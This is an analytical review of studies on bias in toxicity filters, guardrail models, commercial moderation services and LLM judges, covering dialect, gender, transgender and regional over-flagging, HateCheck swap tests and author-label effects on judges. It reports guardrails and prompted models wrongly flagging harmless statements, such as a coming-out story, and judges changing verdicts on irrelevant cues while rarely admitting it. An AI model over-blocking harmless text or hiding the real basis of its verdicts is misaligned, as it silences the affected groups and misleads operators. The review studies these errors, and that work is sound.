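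A tweet's dialect is only a rough guide to its author's race, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier gave Black authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for White authors' tweets. Such direct evidence about authors is scarce. Nobody had labeled these tweets, so the comparison covers scores, not errors. The researchers assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects.

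Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in Standard American English. Developers already train some filters on language-model ratings, including the one used to build FineWeb-Edu.

### Whose pages disappear from training data

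When a filter removes a web page from training data, the page's author isn't notified and can't appeal. Dodge and colleagues could study the effects of C4's blocklist because they had a version of C4 made without it. They found that the list disproportionately removed text in AAE and text about LGBTQ+ people. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) counted AAE pages in both versions, identifying the dialect with the same vocabulary-based method as Sap and colleagues.

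| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Pages classified as AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The difference is large, but many of the pages in the second row may not be AAE. Three native speakers of AAE who checked a sample found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Nearly 15% of the pages classified as AAE in the unfiltered version also overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which often contain listed words. Some of the 37% must therefore be spam and explicit lyrics. But the list probably removed genuine AAE too, because a separate program that looked for 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as "he be driving", found each of them less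 often after filtering.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 trained filters on equal numbers of web pages classified as AAE and as mainstream white English. Thirteen gave the AAE pages lower average scores. The researchers used only pages that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in one dialect or the other. In that range, the native speakers had confirmed the fewest AAE pages in C4. The comparison also used average scores without a threshold, so it doesn't show how many more AAE pages each filter would discard.

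Eleven of the 16 filters also rated transcripts of real AAE conversations higher than both AAE tweets and hip hop lyrics. Because conversation transcripts are rare online, a filter that penalizes lyrics and social media posts will remove a lot of AAE from web data even if it doesn't penalize the dialect's grammar.

Filters can also select by topic. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to examine what filters keep. One filter kept 22% of pages from sites about cleaning services, which raised their share of the collection from 2.2% to 4.3%. Topics aren't demographic groups, but people from different groups write about different things. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on an open multilingual language model, cites a case in which developers treated links shared on Reddit as a sign of quality, and models trained on the resulting data favored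 US-centric views.

### Seven tools on the same sentences

Most of these studies examined one kind of tool at a time. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guardrails on the same English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two filters were blocklists, the one from C4 and a list of slurs called Hatebase. The other two, Dolma's toxicity filter and HateBERT, were trained classifiers. HateBERT is a language model further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a research model. Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe.

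A sentence counted as mentioning a group if it contained a term for a gender identity or nationality, or named a person whose gender and country of birth appear in Wikidata, a public database. A sentence naming a well-known actress therefore counted as a mention of a woman, whoever wrote it. For five of the seven tools, the table gives the share of sentences each one flagged.

| Sentences that mention | C4 blocklist | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
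|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

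The C4 blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. A developer who uses such a blocklist on the training data and such a guardrail on the finished model could remove mentions of the same groups at both stages.

In Stranisci and colleagues' figures, some filters and guardrails do not over-flag marginalized groups, although the paper concludes that all of them do. Hatebase flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, apparently because its list lacks the relevant slurs. Dolma also flagged transgender mentions slightly less often. HateBERT flagged less than 1% of every group, which is too few to judge whether it is biased. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions less often than mentions of men, although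 the paper's text describes the opposite.

They also measured agreement between the tools using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two tools always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The C4 blocklist had a kappa of 0.25 with Llama Guard and about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly, if at all, with the guardrails. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.60.

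Kappa doesn't show the reason for this agreement. The guardrails may be reacting to individual words, much as a blocklist does, in which case their ability to read context helps little. Or the sentences may really contain sexual material, which both kinds of tool are supposed to catch.

### How much of the gap comes from content

The figures in the table are flag rates, so they don't show which flags were wrong. The texts about different groups also differed in ways other than the group, and the blocklist provides a rough check on how much. It flags only texts that contain a listed word, and a list of sexual terms is unlikely to include "Honduran". It flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America, so almost all of them contained a listed word and can't have been typical writing about the region.

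The difference in vocabulary could explain MD-Judge's entire gap between transgender and cisgender mentions. A listed word appeared in 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. A guardrail that ignored gender identity, but flagged about 60% of sentences with a listed word and 7% of those without, would reproduce MD-Judge's results for both kinds of mention.

No such pair of shares fits Llama Guard. Even if Llama Guard flagged nothing without a listed word, the calculation would predict a rate of 34.0% for transgender mentions, below the actual 38.1%. The same calculation for women leaves at least 2 to 5 percentage points unexplained for each guardrail. These remainders could come from a reaction to the group or from sexual content that uses no listed word. As an example of such content, the researchers cite an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" that all four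 filters passed and all three guardrails flagged.

This makes the difference between 38.1% and 21.5% weak evidence that Llama Guard treats the word "transgender" as a sign of harm. The blocklist's own gap can still be harmful, because some of the listed words are slurs that people reclaim and others are ordinary words in health advice.

The Central American sample may also contain many copies of the same text. It has at least 400 sentences, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them and even one flagged sentence in a smaller sample would round to a higher percentage. But web archives contain a lot of duplicated text, and one advertisement repeated across hundreds of pages could produce flag rates near 100% for some tools and near zero for others. HateBERT flagged 0.4% of the Central American sentences, and Dolma flagged 8.1%, its lowest rate for any of the ten regions. These rates are consistent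 with repeated sexual advertising that contains no insults, which filters trained on rude comments would flag at low rates. The confidence intervals don't account for duplication, because they treat every sentence as an independent observation. Counting the distinct sentences and websites would probably show whether duplication explains the result.

It is also unclear which sentences the rates describe. Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated them on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to about 77%.

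Whatever the exact pool was, it is far from ordinary web text. Each guardrail flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of 257,210 sentences that came from the same documents but that no filter had flagged. So 38.1% is not the chance that Llama Guard would flag a typical mention of a transgender person. Selecting sentences this way can also distort comparisons between groups, because it may leave out most of the harmless mentions of one group and keep more of another's.

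To check for mistaken flags, the researchers had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. But the researchers had deliberately chosen more sentences on which the tools disagreed, which are likely to be borderline cases. Sentences that every tool flagged are more likely to be clearly harmful, and these would have been underrepresented. So the percentages don't estimate how often the tools are wrong on web text in general.

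The students weighed the harm of keeping a sentence in training data against the harm of removing it, which is also a different question from the one a guardrail answers. One of them defended the Hyderabad advertisement because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, and many operators would disagree. The two students agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. Their judgments still suggest that the tools discard a good deal of useful text, including medical information and political opinion. The researchers report the percentages only for all groups together, so the results don't show whether flags on text about transgender people or women are wrong more often than other flags.

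### Commercial moderation services

Comparisons of commercial services have similar limits. In Achara and Chhabra's audit, the gap in OpenAI's flag rates was largest for sexual orientation, followed by gender (7.4 percentage points), ethnicity (5.1) and disability (3.3). Each gap is between one majority group, such as men or White people, and everyone else. Achara and Chhabra tested an older OpenAI model, text-moderation-007, so the results may not apply to the current service.

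Among comments about both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's ethnicity gap doubled to 10.4 points, while its gender gap halved to 3.5. An audit that examines one attribute at a time could miss a large disparity for a combination such as Black women, although these figures don't show which combination was responsible.

Google's service had the smallest gaps of the four, close to those of a baseline that flags comments at random. It also flagged a much higher share of comments than the other services, partly because it covers sensitive topics that may be unrelated to safety. These small gaps are not clear evidence of fairness, because a tool that flags nearly everything will flag every group at nearly the same rate.

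Another part of the audit supports the idea that moderation tools depend heavily on particular words. Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 rewrite comments, often in politer language. All four services flagged "Are you really that ignorant?" but passed "Are you truly that uninformed?", which is almost as insulting. Tools that rely on vocabulary will tend to wrongly flag comments from communities that use strong words casually, and to miss abuse from people who write politely.

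### False alarms on harmless statements

The clearest evidence of over-flagging comes from texts that people have already judged harmless. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave six general language models a moderation prompt and items from seven existing safety tests. One test, ToxiGen, consists of statements about demographic groups that human raters had scored for toxicity, of which Hu used 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. Another, ToxiChat, contains conversations that were not chosen for mentioning groups, so it gives a rough comparison.

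| Model | Harmless group statements flagged | Harmful group statements missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% | 2% |

Llama and Mistral both flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo, by contrast, did not flag the claim that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Choosing a model with few false alarms would protect the person who wrote about coming out but leave disabled children exposed to the claim about schools.

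Five of the six models flagged harmless statements about groups more often than harmless conversations. This means little for Llama, which flagged almost everything. The differences for Mistral and Gemma are large (34 and 26 percentage points) and suggest that mentioning a group raises the risk of a false alarm. However, the two tests also differ in other ways, such as length and format, which may explain some of the difference.

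The rates also depend on how the operator prompts the model. Llama flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in another test, XSTest, but only 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". An audit of a prompted model applies only to the prompt it used, and even a small formatting change can alter error rates more than switching models.

Dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than the general models. Averaged over six of the tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items, compared with 32.9% for the general models, but it missed 34.5% of harmful ones. Google's ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%. WildGuard balanced the two kinds of error better, flagging 13.1% of harmless items and missing 10.9% of harmful ones, though its training data overlapped with one of the tests.

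Llama Guard flagged 21.5% of the cisgender mentions that Stranisci and colleagues collected for the web audit, more than four times its rate on harmless test items. So many of those sentences were probably harmful by the standards of these tests, or at least much closer to the borderline.

Hu doesn't break the errors down by group or dialect. A model that wrongly flags a third of harmless statements about groups might flag the same share for every group, or it might flag most of the statements about gay people and few of those about Christians. The test has only 100 harmless statements spread over many groups, which is too few to distinguish these possibilities, and the statements also differ in ways other than the group they mention.

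## Tests in which only the group or the dialect changes

The share of a group's texts that a tool flags depends on how the tool treats each kind of text, and on how common each kind is among that group's texts:

flag rate for a group = sum over kinds of text of (share of the group's texts × flag rate for that kind)

A raw flag rate combines the effect of mentioning a group with the effect of the other words in the text. In Stranisci and colleagues' web sentences, for example, blocklisted words were more common in mentions of transgender people. Rates of missed abuse have the same problem, because people abuse different groups in different words, as *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) describes.

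A counterfactual test changes only the group cue in a text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They measure the average absolute difference between a text's score and the scores of its swapped versions, which is 0.96 for this pair.

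A tool can pass this kind of test and still have unequal error rates, or fail it even though its error rates are equal. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that fails because it is right about every real sentence that mentions each group, but wrong when the group names are swapped. Another classifier might pass by treating every swapped pair alike, but make all its mistakes on a kind of sentence that usually mentions one group.

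### The HateCheck templates

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built test cases from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the 29 tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats. The other 11 contain harmless sentences, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", that resemble hateful ones. The researchers wrote templates with a gap for the group, which they filled with terms for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Five annotators checked each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of cases.

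Two of the tested detectors used the same early language model, BERT, with different training data. One got 35% of the cases about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The other did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37%. Since the two had the same architecture, the training data probably caused the difference.

Jigsaw's Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group. SiftNinja, a commercial service, was also fairly consistent across groups, with 23% to 28% accuracy, but only because it flagged very little. A tool that never flagged anything would score 23% for each group, because 96 of the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups are harmless.

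### Four language models on identical sentences

Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* repeated the comparison in September 2026 with four language models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each model gave a verdict and a short reason. On the full test, all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful cases and accuracy on harmless ones) above 0.95.

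To compare groups, Wang and Song used the 421 shared templates and calculated an excess error for each group g:

Δ(g) = average over templates t of [ e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other groups h ]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 otherwise. They calculated it separately for the 325 hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and the 96 harmless ones, where it is a false alarm. An invented example with five hateful templates and three groups illustrates the calculation:

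| Template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Excess for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The last column averages 0.30, so the excess false-negative rate for women is 30 percentage points. Template 2 contributes 0 because the model misses it for every group. The same calculation gives −30 points for Muslims and 0 for immigrants. The values always add up to zero across groups, so when a model does badly on one group, the others look slightly better than average.

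These are the actual results for the hateful templates, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Women | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, or about 10% of them, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. Because the full test has 2,563 hateful cases, those 32 misses lower Hy4's balanced accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

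### Why the models missed statements about women

The models gave different reasons for different versions of the same sentence. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but labeled the version about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song searched the reasons automatically for such phrases. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate speech against women but caught it against another group, its reason for the version about women described the statement as personal or as not targeting a group, while its reason for at least one other version mentioned that group's protected status. These explanations may not reflect what caused the verdicts.

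Some of these judgments are defensible. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, so a threat to murder "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex. A speaker who says "that trans person" mentions a detail that speakers usually leave out, which makes hostility toward the group a more likely motive. Changing one word can therefore change what a sentence implies about the motive, even though HateCheck gives both versions the same label. This can't explain all the misses, because Hy4 also passed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

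Wang and Song then added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women remained, at 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but both confidence intervals include a reduction of about four points, so the definition may have helped somewhat.

The definition made Hy4 worse on immigrants, raising its excess false-negative rate for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Immigrants are one of the six groups that women are compared with, so those 13 misses alone would lower the excess rate for women by about 0.7 points. Nearly half of Hy4's apparent improvement on women may therefore come from its worse performance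 on immigrants.

### False alarms and reclaimed slurs

Most of the gaps in false-positive rates disappeared when Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. Across all the harmless cases, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), based on at most five mistakes. The paper attributes even this remaining gap to reclaimed slurs, but the shared templates contain none, so something else must explain it.

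The test is also better at finding missed abuse than false alarms. It has only 96 harmless templates, many as simple as "I love [IDENTITY]". A model could classify all of them correctly and still wrongly flag a frank account of coming out or a news report about a hate crime.

The slur errors still matter even though the control removes them. They don't show that GLM reacts to the word "Black", but they do affect people who use those slurs among themselves. Similarly, MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted abuse to condemn it, at about the same rate for every group. A swap test finds no disparity in these mistakes, even though they probably fall most often on groups that attract more abuse.

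All four models were wrong about the same 26 HateCheck cases. Wang and Song estimated that they would have shared only 2.7 errors if they had erred independently, so the actual number was about 9.5 times as high. They calculated the estimate separately for each of HateCheck's tests. For example, if each model were wrong about 10% of the cases in a test, all four would be wrong about the same case only once in 10,000. The result matters to anyone who adds a second model to catch the first one's errors. However, in 24 of the 26 cases, the models flagged abuse of an individual or of an unprotected target, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck doesn't count this as hate speech, but many operators would want it flagged, so these shared errors are mostly a disagreement about definitions.

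### Toxicity ratings in 60 language varieties

Dialect is harder to swap than a group name because it affects the whole text. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) started with English statements from ToxiGen that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. A rule-based program turned them into ten English dialects, including African American English (AAE). The researchers machine-translated the statements into other languages and had a GPT model revise translations that seemed to lose meaning. A second program produced versions in 23 Finnish dialects. For one variety of Bengali, a speaker from Dhaka repeated each translated sentence in their own words, and speech recognition software transcribed the recordings.

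Five language models then rated 380 statements in all 60 varieties. Faisal and colleagues measured how consistent each model's ratings were with the human ratings, across languages, and between each dialect and the standard variety of its language. They calculated the root-mean-square difference across varieties for each statement, averaged these values over all statements, divided by 4 (the largest possible difference) and subtracted the result from 1.

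| Consistency (%) | GPT-4.1 | Mistral-Nemo | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With human ratings | 57.2 | 68.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| Across languages | 91.0 | 85.9 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| Across dialects | 90.8 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Statements rated in every variety | 380 | 61 | 324 | 380 | 13 |

Agreement with people was the weakest for every model. GPT-4.1's ratings typically differed from human ratings by about 1.7 points on the five-point scale, but its ratings of dialect and standard versions differed by less than 0.4. A judge can therefore be consistent across dialects and still be wrong about all of them. Dialect isn't the main cause of this disagreement, since GPT-4.1 scored 66% for standard English and 65% for AAE on a related measure of similarity to the human ratings. *RTP-LX*, which uses prompts that people adapted into 28 languages,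 also reports low agreement between models and human judges, so machine translation is not the only cause either.

Four of the five models were least consistent across the dialects of Finnish. This may be partly because the formula can give lower scores to languages with more dialects. Suppose a model changes its rating by one point for a quarter of the statements in any dialect. With one dialect, the average deviation is 0.25 and the consistency is 94%. With many dialects whose changes are independent, almost every statement has a deviation close to √0.25 = 0.5, and the consistency is about 88%. Finnish has 23 dialects in the test and Norwegian has only one variety besides the standard, so their scores are not directly comparable. The results for Gemma are also weak evidence because only 13 statements had a valid rating in every variety.

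The consistency scores also don't show the direction of the changes. When GPT-4.1 had rated a standard English statement 4 or 5, it gave a lower rating to 48% of the versions in other English dialects. When it had rated the original 1 or 2, it gave a higher rating to only 3% of the versions. For Qwen, the figures were 43% and 27%. In one variety of Sotho, Qwen lowered its rating for 94% of the toxic statements and raised it for 59% of the harmless ones, as if it could barely distinguish the two.

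These figures are evidence that the models under-flag abuse in dialect, and that some of them also over-flag harmless text, but they may overstate both effects. Ratings are likely to move somewhat toward the middle even without any dialect effect, because a statement rated 5 can only move down, and because choosing statements with extreme ratings also selects those whose first rating was unusually high or low by chance. Rewording the same statements in standard English would provide a baseline.

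Translation may also soften an insult. Two bilingual annotators gave 100 English statements an average toxicity rating of 2.51 and 100 Bengali statements 2.46. They gave a 4 or 5 to 30% of the English statements and 25% of the Bengali ones. The models lowered their ratings for 41% to 72% of the toxic statements in standard Bengali, which seems too much for translation alone to explain. For the other languages, Faisal and colleagues relied on automatic measures of translation quality, which may not detect a change in how offensive a sentence sounds.

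### Artificial sentences and artificial dialect

Test sentences are usually simpler than real ones, and those in HateCheck average about nine words. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result only rules out a particular weakness. Using a language model to write more varied cases can create new problems. For example, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) gives "I love being a proud trans individual!" as a test of reclaimed slurs, although the sentence contains no slur.

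Using a model to rewrite text in a dialect can change its meaning as well as its form. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, had a small Llama model rewrite 3,000 statements in five varieties of English, then counted how often hate speech verdicts changed. In one British version, a wish to shoot some children became a wish to give them an old-fashioned "British bashing". The verdict changed from hateful to not hateful, but this may have been entirely due to the change in meaning rather than the dialect.

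GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict for 8.5% of the African American versions and 10.5% of the British ones. Similar rates for such different dialects suggest that much of the effect came from the rewriting itself. The small Llama model also returned a refusal message instead of a rewrite for 372 of the 15,000 texts. If those messages stayed in the test, they would also have caused some of the changes, because a refusal isn't hateful.

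Native speakers disagree about how realistic text converted into their dialect is. In *DialectLLM* (2026), they often described the output of an earlier conversion method as awkward or ungrammatical. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), AAE speakers rated the realism of converted sentences 7.97 out of 10. High ratings don't prove that text is authentic, because they may reward text that matches people's expectations of a dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators thought that text written by language models sounded more like something a Black American would say than real tweets did.

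*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts with real dialect, using 17,479 AAE tweets that a language model translated into SAE and then back into AAE. The researchers asked six models to label each version's sentiment. One measure limits the effect of translation errors by counting a pair only if the model gives the original tweet and the back-translation the same label, and native speakers find the back-translation natural. If the SAE version had lost the tweet's meaning, the back-translation would probably have lost it too and received a different label.

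For Gemma 3, the AAE and SAE labels matched in 84.9% of all pairs and 86.6% of the filtered ones, so translation errors seem to explain little of the inconsistency. The filter favors tweets whose sentiment is easy to label, which should raise agreement, so the 13% mismatch rate among filtered pairs is probably not an overestimate. Harm verdicts could behave differently from these sentiment labels, though. The researchers argue that studies using artificial AAE tend to underestimate the effects of real dialect. The rewrites of Malik and colleagues, which exaggerate dialect and sometimes change the meaning, could instead lead to overestimates.

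### When the verdicts should differ

Swapping one group for another should sometimes change the score. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. Requiring equal scores would mean either passing the insult or flagging the harmless sentence. They expected such cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they examined harmless comments separately and gave them more weight.

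*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) keeps a swapped sentence only if GPT-2, an older language model, assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. The researchers expect a sentence about terrorism to become less probable when another group replaces "Muslim", so the method would exclude that swap and not require the classifier to score the two sentences equally. This avoids treating a stereotype as if it applied equally to every group. But the method relies on stereotypes GPT-2 learned from its training text, and it excludes some of the sentences where a classifier's own stereotypes are most likely to matter.

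Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the right verdict on the same words can depend on who wrote them. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five models on short posts containing LGBTQ+ slurs. When the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, at most 40% of any model's flags were right. The models still over-flagged these posts when the prompt identified the author as a member. A test of whether a model takes the author into account properly has to keep the text fixed, change the stated author and accept different verdicts as correct. An operator without reliable information about authors can't make this distinction in practice, and a user could falsely claim membership to get abuse past the tool.

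## Language models as judges: stated identity, dialect and language

An author's identity can matter when judging the use of a reclaimed slur, but it should make no difference for most of the answers that LLM judges grade, such as an explanation of why the sky is blue. The dialect or language of the answer shouldn't matter either, as long as it suits the reader. In the most direct test of author labels, judges largely ignored gender and race. However, they rate speakers of African American English (AAE) less favorably, and they score the same answer differently in different languages.

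### Grading one answer and choosing between two

A judge that grades a single answer returns a score, often from 1 to 5, which an operator can compare with a threshold. In a pairwise comparison, the judge only picks the better of two answers.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate what should affect a verdict from what should not. An ideal judge's verdict depends only on the quality Q of each answer R, given the instruction I:

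verdict = f(Q(I, R₁), Q(I, R₂))

A real judge may also respond to irrelevant features Z of each answer, and to the context C that surrounds them:

verdict = f(Q(I, R₁), Q(I, R₂), Z₁, Z₂, C)

A judge is biased if changing Z or C systematically changes its verdicts while the quality stays the same. If it misjudges the quality, for example because it can't follow a proof, that is an error, not a bias.

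Group cues can enter at each of these points. The answer may be written in a dialect, the context may include a note about the author, and the instruction may include the user's identity. The user's identity is sometimes relevant, since good advice about cancer screening depends on the patient's sex.

Scoring answers individually and choosing between pairs expose different biases. Suppose a judge gives two English answers scores of 3.4 and 2.9, and adds half a point to everything in Hindi, so the Hindi versions get 3.9 and 3.4. In a pairwise choice the first answer wins in both languages, so the bias has no effect. But if the operator accepts answers that score at least 3.5, neither English answer passes and one of the Hindi ones does. The bias affects a pairwise choice only when the two answers carry different cues, such as different languages.

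### Labels that name the author's group

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how explicit cues affect pairwise choices. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of stories, and added a sentence giving the gender of each text's author. One version described the first author as male and the second as female, and the other swapped the labels. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, picked the better text and gave a short reason.

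The researchers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. But they report net differences, meaning how much more often the judge picked the first text with one label than with the other. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's explanations that mention the label.

The table gives the net shifts for four of the six judges on the story pairs, in percentage points. A negative number means the judge favored the opposite label.

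| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward "male" over "female" | −2 | +1 | −6 | −2 |
| Toward "Black" over "White" | 0 | +3 | +4 | +8 |
| Toward "old" over "young" | +8 | +7 | +29 | +15 |
| Toward "educated" over "uneducated" | +8 | +19 | +65 | +46 |
| Explanations that mention education | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% | 5.5% |

Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most six points, in no consistent direction across judges and datasets. Ethnicity labels also produced small shifts, though on the stories, the five judges whose figures are clear either showed no shift or favored "Black". Education produced the largest shift in the experiment. Qwen3-235B favored stories by "educated" authors by 74 points but mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations.

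A label can change many of a judge's verdicts and still produce a net shift near zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 11 verdicts moved toward "male" and 9 toward "female", the reported shift would be two points even though 20 verdicts had changed. With 20 changes in random directions, the net shift would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the test can't distinguish a shift of a few points from zero. It can rule out a gender or ethnicity effect anywhere near the size of the education effect.

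A judge could arguably treat an author's education as some evidence of whether a hard-to-check factual answer is correct. There is much less reason to do so for a story, which the judge can assess by reading it. Because access to education differs by race, origin and class, a judge that ignores race labels could still disadvantage some groups if it sees information about an author's schooling.

Other experiments have found that a stated identity changes verdicts more often. Zhou, Huang and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" at the start of the better answer in each pair. With the race sentences, 12.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, as did 25.5% of those from OpenAI's o4-mini. But the researchers added nothing comparable to the other answer, so some verdicts may have changed because "I am black" is an odd way to open an answer to a math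 question, and not because of racial bias.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) told a small Qwen judge that one of two assistants belonged to a particular group, which changed 12.2% of its verdicts. As a control, they instead added an irrelevant passage about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, which changed 10.8%. Most of the apparent identity effect may therefore come from adding any irrelevant text.

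### Three results that seem to conflict

In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rate the match between an advertisement and a search query as good, fair or bad. They used real advertisements with invented queries such as "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male", and ran each combination ten times. For one engineering advertisement, GPT-4o answered "bad" seven times when the query mentioned females and never when it mentioned males. For a nursing advertisement, it answered "bad" all ten times for males and never for females.

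A third study, summarized in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, found that language models rated women and people of color slightly higher than White men, often by just a few percentage points. Prasanna Tambe and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral the résumés and interview transcripts of job candidates, changing only names and pronouns. The difference remained when they changed the prompt or removed the transcripts. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training the models to avoid bias.

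Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Marioriyad and colleagues asked models which text was better, and Tambe's team asked them how good a candidate was. A relevance judge rates how well two things match, so a learned association between men and engineering directly affects its rating. Embedding-based retrieval systems have the same weakness.

Averaging can also hide stereotypes. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to predict relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored the engineering advertisement 0.597 lower for females than for males, and the nursing advertisement 0.625 higher. The average gap across the two advertisements is 0.014 in favor of females. An auditor who reported only this average would conclude that the model was nearly neutral, although it steers women and men toward different jobs.

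The small advantage in the hiring study is also compatible with the small shifts in the author-label test. If the differences in quality within pairs follow a normal distribution, a label worth 5% of a standard deviation would decide only the closest pairs and produce a net shift of about four points, too small to detect with 100 pairs. By the same calculation, the 74-point shift means the education label outweighed a quality difference of about 1.1 standard deviations.

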